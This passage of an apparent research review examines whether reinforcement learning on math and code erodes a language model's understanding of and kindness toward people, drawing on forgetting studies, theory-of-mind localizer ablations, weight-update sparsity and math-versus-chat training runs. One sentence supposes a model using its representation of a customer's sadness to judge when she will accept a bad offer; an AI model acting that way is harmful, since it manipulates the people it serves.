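Several studies compare RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers from another source. RL is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from outputs it has just produced. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a model with 3 billion weights on math, science questions or tool use. When the two methods reached equal skill on the new task, RL had left performance on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had reduced it considerably.

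Their explanation uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71 percent in the language models. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved, under simplifying conditions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the model with the smallest divergence from the starting one among those that are always right.

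Suppose a model answers a student's question correctly and kindly 30 percent of the time, correctly but curtly 10 percent of the time, and wrongly the other 60 percent. The nearest model that is always right drops the wrong answers, which leaves 75 percent kind answers and 25 percent curt ones. The ratio of kind to curt answers is still three to one, although the reward did not depend on kindness. Supervised training on a textbook's curt solutions would instead make every answer curt.

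*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar result for a simple classifier. Training on correct example answers can still cause forgetting if the model also learns their style, whereas RL with exact gradients treats equally correct answers alike. With a finite sample of prompts, even RL doesn't treat them exactly alike, so the ratio of kind to curt answers could drift in a real training run.

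*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fact that RL causes less forgetting than supervised training to on-policy data. Many RL recipes also penalize moving away from the starting model, but removing that penalty left forgetting about the same in most cases, and Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty either. Chen and colleagues tested their explanation in simulations that represent the model's existing knowledge as a bell curve. When the simulated model had a separate curve for the new task, RL moved that curve and left the old one largely unchanged, while supervised training lowered the old curve's overlap with its target by 0.12. When a single curve had to represent both, RL forgot slightly more than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64).

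By analogy, RL on integer problems should leave a model's kindness intact if consoling a customer and solving a problem are separate modes for the model, but it might not if the model has one general manner for both.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares RL with supervised training on science questions in a 3-billion-weight model. The model kept 72.5 percent of the attention heads (units that move information between words) in its original circuit after RL, and 59.0 percent after supervised training. The RL model forgot less even though it diverged more from the original, which conflicts with the rule that Shenfeld and colleagues propose. The circuit answered chemistry questions, so its survival is weak evidence about social circuitry.

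Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models, including several widely used ones, before and after further training. They counted the individual questions that a model got right before and wrong afterwards, because gains on other questions can hide these losses in an average score. For training on reasoning, supervised and RL methods had such similar effects that the researchers did not separate them. Forgetting was mostly low, but when the training started from a base model (one with only pretraining), it was moderate for general knowledge and high for culture. Knowing a country's customs is closer to understanding a person than algebra is, but it is still a different skill.

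These experiments mainly measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring a disposition, by including two safety tests among their tests of skills a model might lose.

### When related training does more harm

In the protection argument, overlap between a skill and a disposition is an advantage. Other research gives reasons to expect the opposite. Seawell and colleagues describe the idea that skills from related domains compete for the same representations inside a model, while skills from unrelated domains tend not to disturb each other. On this view, training on conversations should damage a model's dispositions toward people more than training on code does, and they found this pattern when they tested compassion for animals.

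Older experiments suggest a more complicated relationship between task similarity and forgetting. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) varied how much the second of two image tasks resembled the first, and forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. The network also forgot less when it represented the two tasks differently.

*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) explains the peak with a network that has two hidden units and learns two tasks, each of which needs only one unit. After the first task, one unit is specialized and the other is idle. If the second task is unrelated, the network mostly learns it with the idle unit and leaves the specialized one alone. If the second task is the same, the network reuses the specialized unit, which hardly has to change. If the tasks are somewhat alike, the network still reuses the specialized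 unit but has to change it more, which worsens its performance on the first task.

A simple formula roughly reproduces the shape of the real curves, which are less regular. Let $V$ be the similarity of the tasks, from 0 to 1. If the tendency to reuse the old unit is proportional to $V$ and the damage from reusing it is proportional to $1-V$, the expected damage is proportional to $V(1-V)$, which is zero when $V$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $V$ is one half.

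The peak may also depend on spare capacity. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) derived the expected forgetting exactly for a linear model that learns two tasks in turn. Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity when the model had many more parameters than the data required, but it fell steadily as similarity rose when the model had barely enough parameters to fit the data. It isn't obvious which case better describes a large language model in RL. Most research on catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of an old skill while learning a new one, also comes from supervised learning, as *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

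If the peak carries over, coding would probably do little harm because it is far from kindness, and training that directly rewards kindness would do little harm because it is close. The danger would come from tasks in between, which use the same reading of a person for a different purpose. For example, a sales agent and a considerate friend both need to notice that somebody is short of money, but the agent uses this to choose a pitch, while the friend uses it to decide whether to mention the price. In the toy model, the sales agent's task corresponds to the one that needs the shared weight at 0.3.

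The obvious remedy is to mix examples of the old behavior into the new training. Lee and colleagues found that this works extremely well when the tasks are either unrelated or nearly identical, but at intermediate similarity it could do worse than restraining changes to important weights. Luo and colleagues also tried a restraint, steadily pulling the weights back toward their pretrained values. When the pull was strong enough, the network kept its understanding of deleted expansions for the whole run but still stopped producing them. So a restraint may preserve the circuitry for kindness without keeping the model's behavior kind.

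### What a larger share of social tasks should do

Suppose a developer replaces some of a run's coding tasks with conversations but keeps the run the same length. The accounts predict different results.

| Account | Ability to read people | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Use maintains circuitry | Better preserved, mostly thanks to the first few percent | Better preserved, as far as it shares weights with the ability |
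| Unused circuitry barely fades | Little difference | Little difference |
| On-policy RL stays close to its starting point | Little change on tasks the model already does well | Little change unless kind replies score better or worse |
| Related tasks compete for representations | Better at whatever the conversations reward | Worse than with coding alone, most of all when the tasks use the ability for another purpose |
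| The direction of the reward decides | Better wherever it earns reward | Better if kindness scores well, worse if deceit does |

A rise in kindness after social training wouldn't by itself support the maintenance account, since the reward model may have scored kind replies higher. A cleaner test would use conversations that reward understanding the customer but not kindness, like the τ-bench task in which Mei Davis's sadness doesn't affect the score. It would also need a run trained only on coding, because if kindness hardly falls in that run, the social tasks had little loss to prevent.

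If kindness falls, briefly retraining the model on kind replies would help to show why. A quick recovery, as in the network whose French came back at once, would suggest that the circuitry had survived and the model had stopped using it. If recovery were no faster than learning from scratch, that would suggest the circuitry was gone.

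## Interpretability studies: social circuitry and the weights that reinforcement learning changes

Interpretability researchers study how networks work internally. Some look for shared circuitry by switching off parts of a model and testing which abilities get worse. Others compare a model's weights before and after RL to see which ones changed. These experiments measure abilities, so they provide only indirect evidence about kindness.

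### How a localizer works

A *localizer* is a set of test items that identifies the parts of a brain or a network that respond to one kind of thinking. Neuroscientists developed the method for brain scanners, and in a well-known version, volunteers read some stories about false beliefs and others about outdated photographs. Both contain a description that no longer matches reality, but only the belief stories require the reader to think about someone's mind. Brain regions that respond more to the belief stories may be involved in theory of mind.

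*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models. In one of its belief stories, Tom drops his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The model has to choose where Tom will look first. In a control story, a transit agency reschedules a bus to leave an hour later, but the old printed schedules are still circulating. The model has to choose what time those schedules show.

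The researchers record the activity of every *unit*, meaning a single number in the output of one of the network's layers, just before the model answers. They then compare each unit's activity on the two kinds of story:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_B - \bar a_C}{\sqrt{s_B^2/n_B + s_C^2/n_C}}$$

Here $\bar a_B$ and $\bar a_C$ are the unit's average activity on belief and control stories, $s_B$ and $s_C$ are the standard deviations, and $n_B$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of stories. A $t$ far from zero means that the two averages differ by more than the unit's ordinary variation would explain. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on belief stories and 0.5 on controls, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on both. With 100 stories of each kind, $t$ is 3.5, a value that chance alone would rarely produce. With only 10 of each, $t$ falls to 1.1, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

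The researchers then *ablate* the selected units, which means setting them to zero, and test the model again. A lower score alone doesn't show that these units matter for theory of mind, because zeroing any 1 percent of a network may lower its performance. So they also ablate an equal number of control units, here ones with $t$ close to zero, and check whether ablating the selected units lowers the score more.

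### Understanding beliefs and understanding hints

Tsvilodub and colleagues investigated whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for *pragmatics*, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, a booking agent uses pragmatics to interpret "I have a meeting at nine" as a request for an early flight.

The researchers first compared 48 openly available models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of $r = 0.68$. Larger models do better at most things, so some correlation would appear even without shared circuitry. But after they accounted for model size and whether a model had been fine-tuned, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language did.

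They then ablated units in 20 of the models, using eight variants of the localizer. On average, ablating the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 (95 percent interval 0.14 to 0.35) and pragmatics performance by 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39). These drops were larger than those from ablating control units, by 0.06 on theory of mind (0.02 to 0.11) and 0.07 on pragmatics (0.02 to 0.12).

These figures come from a regression that normally works in log-odds. On that scale, if a model starts with 70 percent of its theory-of-mind answers right, zeroing the selected units lowers its score to about 64.5 percent, and zeroing the control units lowers it to about 65.9 percent. About three quarters of the drop therefore comes from zeroing that many units of any kind, and only a quarter from zeroing the social ones in particular.

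The results did not confirm the prediction that losing the selected units would hurt pragmatics more than general language, as it should if those units are mainly social. The estimated difference was 0.17, but its interval included zero (−0.07 to 0.41). General language showed no clear decline either, at 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35), though the loss could be as large as the one in theory of mind. The intervals are probably wide because the researchers had only two language datasets.

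The averages also hide large differences between the four sets of stories. The table gives the results for the simpler of two ways of selecting units.

| Stories | What the model has to judge | Fall in theory of mind | Fall beyond that from control units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money games | Why a player rejects an offer | 0.59 (0.46 to 0.73) | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) |
| Hidden beliefs and desires | Where Tom will look for his keys | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) |
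| Communication | Whether a remark is literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.28) | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) |
| Moral intent | Whether it is permissible to endanger someone knowingly | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.32) | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) |

The money games work best as localizers and have the most closely matched controls. In one of them, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The belief question asks what Ben thinks Nora was doing, and the control question asks how much money Ben will have. Both questions use the same story, so they differ only in whether answering requires thinking about Ben's mind. But ablating the units they identified also clearly damaged general language ability (0.36, interval 0.06 to 0.64), so even the best localizer found something broader than theory of mind.

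### Keeping track of the keys

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 13 of the models further tests, including tests of analogies and of *entity tracking*, the ability to follow which things are where as a text goes on. The entity-tracking test describes several boxes and asks what one of them contains. For most sets of stories, ablating the selected units hurt entity tracking even more than it hurt theory of mind or pragmatics. The effect on analogies was smaller or inconsistent. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely partly on the machinery for tracking entities.

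To answer the question about Tom, a model has to remember both where the keys are and where Tom last saw them. A short program makes much the same demand:

```
keys = "bowl"
tom = keys
keys = "drawer"
```

After the last line, `tom` still holds "bowl". A model that writes or debugs code has to keep old values apart from new ones all the time, and it may do so with the same circuitry it uses to track Tom's outdated belief.

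If so, coding and customer service differ less sharply than they seemed to. Coding with unit tests rewards a model very little for reading people, but that estimate covers only what the score depends on, not which circuitry the model uses to earn it. RL on code could maintain the record-keeping part of theory of mind even if no person ever appeared in the training. A model might then still pass stories like Tom's after long training on coding tasks alone.

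There is some evidence that code exercises this ability. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) compared models before and after additional training on large amounts of code. Entity tracking improved clearly in the versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion weights and in DeepSeek's models, but only slightly in two smaller models. This is only indirect evidence about RL, because these models learned to predict code, whereas RL would reward them for writing code that passes tests. Training experiments are needed to find out whether RL on math or code raises scores on social tests.

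The choice of tests may also exaggerate the overlap. False-belief stories make up a large share of the theory-of-mind datasets, and many of these stories ask where someone will look for an object. Tracking objects helps much less in understanding Mei Davis, a τ-bench retail customer who is in debt and sad. Training on coding tasks might preserve a model's ability to track who saw what without helping it understand how debt affects someone's mood.

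### A math localizer that damages theory of mind

An earlier experiment seems to show even more sharing. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used two localizers on 11 language models. The social localizer compared 10 false-belief stories with 10 false-photograph stories, and the math localizer compared addition and subtraction of numbers between 100 and 200 with the same operations on numbers up to 20. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the math localizer's top 1 percent of units lowered scores more than ablating the social localizer's top 1 percent.

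Math and theory of mind may share circuitry. The math localizer comes from research on a brain system that becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task, including arithmetic, memory tests and logic puzzles. A language model may also have units that it needs for any difficult problem, including following a long story about who knows what. If so, RL on integer problems would use some of the units that theory of mind requires, and a developer would get some protection without adding social tasks.

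Or perhaps the localizers don't work, as the rest of the results suggest. Ablating either localizer's units did not do significantly more damage than ablating control units on benchmarks in that localizer's own subject. On a standard set of math problems, ablating the control units with the lowest $t$ values did significantly *more* damage than ablating the math localizer's units. If those units aren't especially important for math, the harm to theory of mind from ablating them can't show that theory of mind depends on math circuitry. Jamaa and colleagues doubt that the method can distinguish the two skills.

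With only 10 stories of each kind, noise easily masks a real difference between units, as it did for the invented unit with a $t$ of 1.1. The selection still produces a full list, because it takes the top 1 percent of units whether or not any are social. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, that is about 1,300 of roughly 131,000 units.

The choice of control units is also a problem, because Jamaa and colleagues took the units with the lowest $t$ values, which are negative. A unit with a strongly negative $t$ responds much more to outdated photographs than to false beliefs, so it distinguishes between the two kinds of story. Tsvilodub and colleagues, who looked for large differences in either direction, would have put many such units in the social network. It isn't surprising that removing the control units does damage.

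The later study avoided both problems by using 100 stories of each kind and control units with $t$ close to zero, which probably helps explain why it found an effect. But it used just as many stories about communication and moral intent, and ablating the units selected with those stories harmed theory of mind no more than ablating the controls did. The ablation results so far give moderate support for overlap between theory of mind and pragmatics, and almost none for overlap between theory of mind and math.

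### A few weights with large effects

Instead of units, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for individual weights that theory of mind depends on. They estimated the sensitivity of each weight $w_i$ from its average squared gradient over $n$ stories:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

The loss $\ell_j$ measures how badly the model predicts the correct answer to story $j$. A large $F_i$ means a small change in weight $i$ would affect the answers a lot. The researchers took the weights with the largest $F_i$, left out those that were also very sensitive on ordinary web text, and replaced each of the others with the average of the remaining weights in its matrix.

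Changing about 0.001 percent of the weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply lowered theory-of-mind scores. The average score fell from 61.7 to 49.0 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 66.9 to 43.4 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. Random changes had no such effect. Wu and colleagues tried about 25 sizes for the set of weights and reported the one that lowered each model's score the most, so these figures overstate the typical drop.

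The damage also extended beyond social reasoning. Most of the models became worse at repeating a passage word for word and at MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. The chat version of Llama 3 8B improved from 87.5 to 96.0 percent on false-belief stories in which somebody sees only the misleading label on a closed container. When the container was open and the person could see what was in it, the model's score fell from 41 to 17 percent. A model that had lost its theory of mind shouldn't improve at false beliefs, so it seems more likely that this one had stopped making proper use of some of the details in the story.

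Wu and colleagues describe a mechanism that fits this. Most of the models represent word order by rotating internal vectors through an angle that depends on each word's position. The sensitive weights affect the largest components of these vectors. Changing the weights disturbed the model's attention (how much it draws on each earlier word), shifting some of it to irrelevant places such as commas. Jamba, which doesn't use this rotation, lost no performance when the researchers changed its sensitive weights, and its average score rose slightly.

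So these weights seem to help a model keep its place in a text. A model needs that both to understand Tom and to fix a bug in a long program, so RL on code would correct changes that made the model lose its place. This kind of sharing is probably common. It protects the general reading ability that theory of mind requires, but not anything the model uses only for people.

### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

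Researchers can also start with the weights that RL changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after RL. RL left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged to within 0.00001, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of RL, kept 86 percent of its weights unchanged.

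The changed weights were spread almost evenly through nearly all of the network's weight matrices. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models, with equal or better scores.

They attribute the pattern mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers also left most weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text changed more than 90 percent of them. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues found much the same for forgetting.

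The set of changed weights is partly repeatable. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60 percent of their changed weights, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. In a comparison more relevant here, Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same starting model once on a general mixture of preferred and rejected chat responses and once on correct and incorrect math solutions. Both runs used DPO, a method that learns from such pairs without generating new answers during training. The math run changed 14.6 percent of the weights, and the chat run also changed 67.1 percent of those, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance.

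Math training and chat training therefore change many of the same weights. The protection argument requires something like this overlap, but interference requires it too, because one kind of training can damage the results of another only through weights that both affect. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights changed but not in which direction, so we can't tell from their figures whether the math run strengthened or undid what the chat run would have taught.

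### Unchanged, or changed too little to see?

Part of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store and run these models in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format that is precise to two or three decimal digits. The gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02, the size of the example weight in the drift calculation, the gap is about 0.00012, and a change of less than half that is lost in rounding. At a learning rate of 0.000001, training would have to push the weight in the same direction for about 60 steps before the stored value changed.

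Whether the small changes are kept depends on the training setup. As *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains, the standard setup keeps a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where small changes accumulate until they are large enough to show up in the 16-bit version. If the optimizer updates the 16-bit weights directly, it loses those changes for good. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise distinguishes updates to a 32-bit copy, which can change every weight, from direct 16-bit training, which needs a higher learning rate to make up for the changes lost to rounding.

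*The Path Not Taken* (2025) objects to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used to count unchanged weights. The tolerance is much smaller than the gap between neighboring values that the number format can store near 0.02, but larger than the gap for small weights. A weight of 0.0005 can therefore move by two gaps, or 1.5 percent of its value, and still count as unchanged. A recount that accounted for the number format found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. RL still changed far fewer weights, but nearly two thirds of them in the most extreme case.

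Both methods store their results in the same format, so rounding alone can't explain the difference between them, but the size of the changes might. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that supervised fine-tuning moved the weights 10 to 100 times as far overall as RL did. Many more of RL's changes would then be too small to show up after rounding, so a weight that looks unchanged may have been changing slowly throughout training.

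This matters little for a finished model, which runs on the rounded weights, so changes lost in rounding can't affect how it treats people. It matters more for long training runs, because small changes to the circuitry for kindness may build up in the 32-bit copy during a short run without appearing in the rounded weights. A run ten times as long may make those changes large enough to survive rounding.

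### One dominant direction

Cai and colleagues also looked at the structure of the change. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original values from the values after RL and split the difference $\Delta W$ into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots$$

Each part responds to one pattern $v_i$ in the matrix's input by adding one pattern $u_i$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The researchers kept only the strongest part of every matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the original model. Across eight models, this recovered about 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. One part per matrix wasn't enough for supervised fine-tuning, which needed many more.

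Mukherjee and colleagues had reported that RL's changes are almost "full-rank", meaning the sum has nearly as many parts as the matrix allows. The two results are compatible, because a very weak part adds as much to the rank as a strong one.

Cai and colleagues found that the strongest part of the update also changed in a nearly straight line during training, at least in many of the matrices. This suggests that the main effect of RL on a network is more like the steady push in the drift calculation than the random noise. If that effect disturbs circuitry that kindness depends on, the damage should accumulate with every step. Otherwise, the update may do little harm, because the rest of it is comparatively weak.

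Their benchmarks tested reasoning, so they don't show which part of the update, if any, changes how a model treats people. A fairly easy test would be to add only the strongest part to the original model and measure its compassion as well as its math. If the model solved problems as well as the fully trained one but stayed as kind as the original, any loss of kindness from full training would be an avoidable side effect.

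### Does RL reach the social circuitry?

Reinforcement learning almost certainly changes some of the weights in a model's social circuitry, because it changes so many weights overall. Suppose it changes 20 percent of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model. Of the 80,000 weights that Wu and colleagues might identify in such a model, about 16,000 would change by chance alone. A unit that receives input through 4,096 weights would have about 800 of them changed, so almost every unit on a localizer's list would have some changed input weights.

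A comparison with chance would be more useful, but neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Tsvilodub and colleagues made one. Researchers could train one model on math and another on conversations, then check in each model whether the weights that matter for theory of mind changed more or less than its other weights.

Even that wouldn't show whether the changes did any harm. A direct test would be to restore only the socially sensitive weights to their values from before RL. If the model regained more of its understanding of people than it did when an equal number of random weights were restored, the changes to the socially sensitive weights had caused the loss.

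### From understanding to kindness

Overlap with theory of mind doesn't establish overlap with kindness, because the units that let a model work out where Tom will look for his keys may not be the ones that make it gentle with Mei Davis. The moral-intent stories in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment come closest to kindness. In one, Anna has read a warning that a rock ledge may collapse but urges her friend to step onto it anyway, and the friend falls to her death. The model has to say whether urging her was permissible. A model could correctly condemn Anna without being kind to anybody, and the researchers didn't measure how the models treated people after the ablations.

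Research on emotions is somewhat more relevant. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), these representations follow the emotional tone of a conversation, and manipulating them changes the model's outputs. That paper disputes Anthropic's description of them as "functional emotions", partly because they don't reorganize attention and motivation as emotions do in animals.

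Kindness depends more on whose emotions these represent and how the model uses them than on whether they are real emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. A model could use its representation of Mei Davis's sadness to reply gently, or to judge when she is most likely to accept a bad offer.

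The emotion representations do suggest where a shared part might be. If a model uses the same representation of sadness to recognize a customer's sadness and to write a considerate reply, then training that rewards recognition would help preserve a representation that kindness depends on. In the toy model, that representation would be the shared weight, and whatever turns recognition into consideration would be the "care" weight.

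A localizer for that second part would have to keep the model's understanding constant. Researchers could give a model the same message from a sad customer in two conditions, get it to reply considerately in one and curtly in the other, and select the units whose activity differs. They could then ablate those units and test both kindness and theory of mind. If the model became curt with sad customers but could still tell that they were sad, rewarding it for understanding people wouldn't be enough to keep it kind.

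## Training experiments: math, code and chat compared

Yin and colleagues trained copies of the same model on math and on chat to compare the effects. Their main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights, and differed only in their prompts and reward. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the RL algorithm PPO, which resembles GRPO but compares each answer's score with a second network's prediction instead of a group average.

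The *math* prompts are competition problems, such as finding the probability that the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 form an odd number when arranged at random. The *web* prompts are questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, that have known answers. The *chat* prompts are open requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward model can score all three kinds, but a *verifier*, which checks the final answer, can score only the math and web prompts.

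The table gives the main results in percent. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the trained model and an older OpenAI model answer the same user requests, and the score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the trained model's reply. The AlpacaEval scores include a correction for length because judges tend to favor long replies.

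| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half math, half chat | Verifier for math, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
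| Half math, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved math almost as much as math training did, although only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts were about math. Math training also improved conversation, but models trained on math scored less than half as high on AlpacaEval as models trained on chat.

### Why chat training helps with math

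The base model could probably already solve many of the problems, and math and chat training may both have taught it to do so more reliably. On three recent years of a hard competition exam, math training with a verifier nearly doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt, from 7.7 to 14.3 percent, and chat training raised it to 11.7 percent. When each model had 32 attempts per problem, the base model solved 33.3 percent, the chat-trained model 36.7 percent, and the math-trained model 38.9 percent, only about a sixth more than the base model.

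A run with only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4 percent and achieved well over half of the improvement that 5,000 prompts produced.

Part of the improvement comes from the model learning to format its answers properly. The math run scored 7.3 percent on HumanEval after one pass through the prompts and 81.1 percent after five. Yin and colleagues attribute the low early scores mostly to response format. Repairing the line breaks in code written by a larger base model, with 8 billion weights, raised its score on another programming benchmark from 9.8 to 43.1 percent without any training.

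They argue that format doesn't explain the gains on MATH500. In the runs they compared, the share of answers with correct reasoning but the wrong format fell only from 1.8 percent to 0.8 percent or less, while the share with reasoning errors fell from 26.6 percent to between 19.6 and 21.6 percent. However, they counted answers that kept repeating the same characters or merely restated the problem as reasoning errors, so some of the decline in those errors may come from the model learning to finish an answer.

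Another likely reason is that people prefer correct answers, so a reward model trained on their preferences learns something about correctness. Training on math prompts with the reward model brought the MATH500 score to 78.8 percent without any reference answers.

### Why math training helps less with conversation

Math training raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9 percent, which is more surprising because a verifier that checks the final answer gives no credit for anything else people like in a reply. Much of this gain may again come from learning to answer and then stop. On Arena-Hard, about a quarter of the base model's replies ran to the length limit, compared with 3.2 percent after math training.

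Results from a different starting model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, support this explanation. Math training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Chat training raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. Once a model can answer as an assistant, math training seems to add little to its conversational ability.

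The Llama run is also more relevant to the worry about erosion, because Llama started with a conversational manner it could lose. A base model has hardly any, so its scores can only go up. Sixty rounds of training on nothing but competition problems didn't lower either of Llama's scores, though commercial training runs are far longer.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Chat training with a reward model scored 31.3 points higher on AlpacaEval than math training with a verifier. Switching from the verifier to the reward model on the same math prompts added 4.4 points, and then switching to chat prompts added the other 26.9. On these figures, the change of prompts seems to matter about six times as much as the change of reward.

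That ratio is misleading because the effect of the reward depends on the prompts. On web prompts, switching to the reward model adds 12.7 points. Equally correct replies to a competition problem can't differ much in usefulness, so the reward model has fewer differences to score than it does on questions about business or history. The comparison also lacks a run with chat prompts and a verifier, because open requests have no reference answer to check.

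Changing only the prompts also has little effect. Switching from math to web prompts while keeping the verifier adds only 5.2 points on AlpacaEval. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, scored 30.3, about the same as the model trained on math.

Something similar probably applies to kindness in customer service. A language model can't learn much consideration from integer problems, even if the reward model scores considerate replies highly, or from conversations with sad customers if the reward comes from τ-bench's database check.

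### Mixtures and the order of training

With the reward model scoring everything, replacing half of the math prompts with chat prompts left MATH500 almost unchanged (78.6 against 78.8 percent). It also closed about three quarters of the gap to pure chat training on AlpacaEval and nearly four fifths on Arena-Hard. Going from no chat prompts to half therefore improved chat scores more than going from half to all. The toy model with one weight predicted a similar curve for protection, but this experiment measured how well a model learned to chat, not how well it kept something it already had. No mixture had less than half chat prompts, so the results don't show what a 5 percent share would do.

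The run with two rewards, which used the verifier for the math half, scored slightly higher on MATH500 than the run with one reward model, 81.0 against 78.6. That difference could be chance, because a repeat of the run with one reward model scored 80.6. The repeat scored 52.5 on AlpacaEval, still well above the 46.5 from the run with two rewards.

Yin and colleagues also trained models in two stages, each as long as one of the original runs.

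| Order of training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat, then math | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then web | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
| Math, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web, then chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |

The run that trained on chat and then math comes closest to testing whether math training makes a model lose what it learned from conversation. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 9 points, but its Arena-Hard score didn't fall. If math had damaged the model's general ability to converse, both scores should have fallen.

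The AlpacaEval score also shifts easily. Chat training with smaller reward models produced scores of about 54 instead of 61.2, while Arena-Hard rose slightly. In the original chat run, the AlpacaEval score was 45.1 after ten passes and rose to 61.2 over the last five. The 9 points that math training removed may have been a late and fragile gain. It would help to know how the replies changed, for example whether they just became terser or started to miss what the user wanted.

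### Larger models and another judge

The asymmetry was just as large in Qwen3-8B-Base. After training on math with a verifier, the model scored 82.4 percent on MATH500 and 35.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 81.0 and 63.6 after training on chat.

The judge in the main experiments was another Qwen model, which might favor related models or have similar preferences. When Yin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 after math training and 21.9 after chat training. Both judges scored chat training higher, but its lead shrank from 31.3 points with the Qwen judge to 13.0 with Gemini.

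### Math-only training and what it leaves alone

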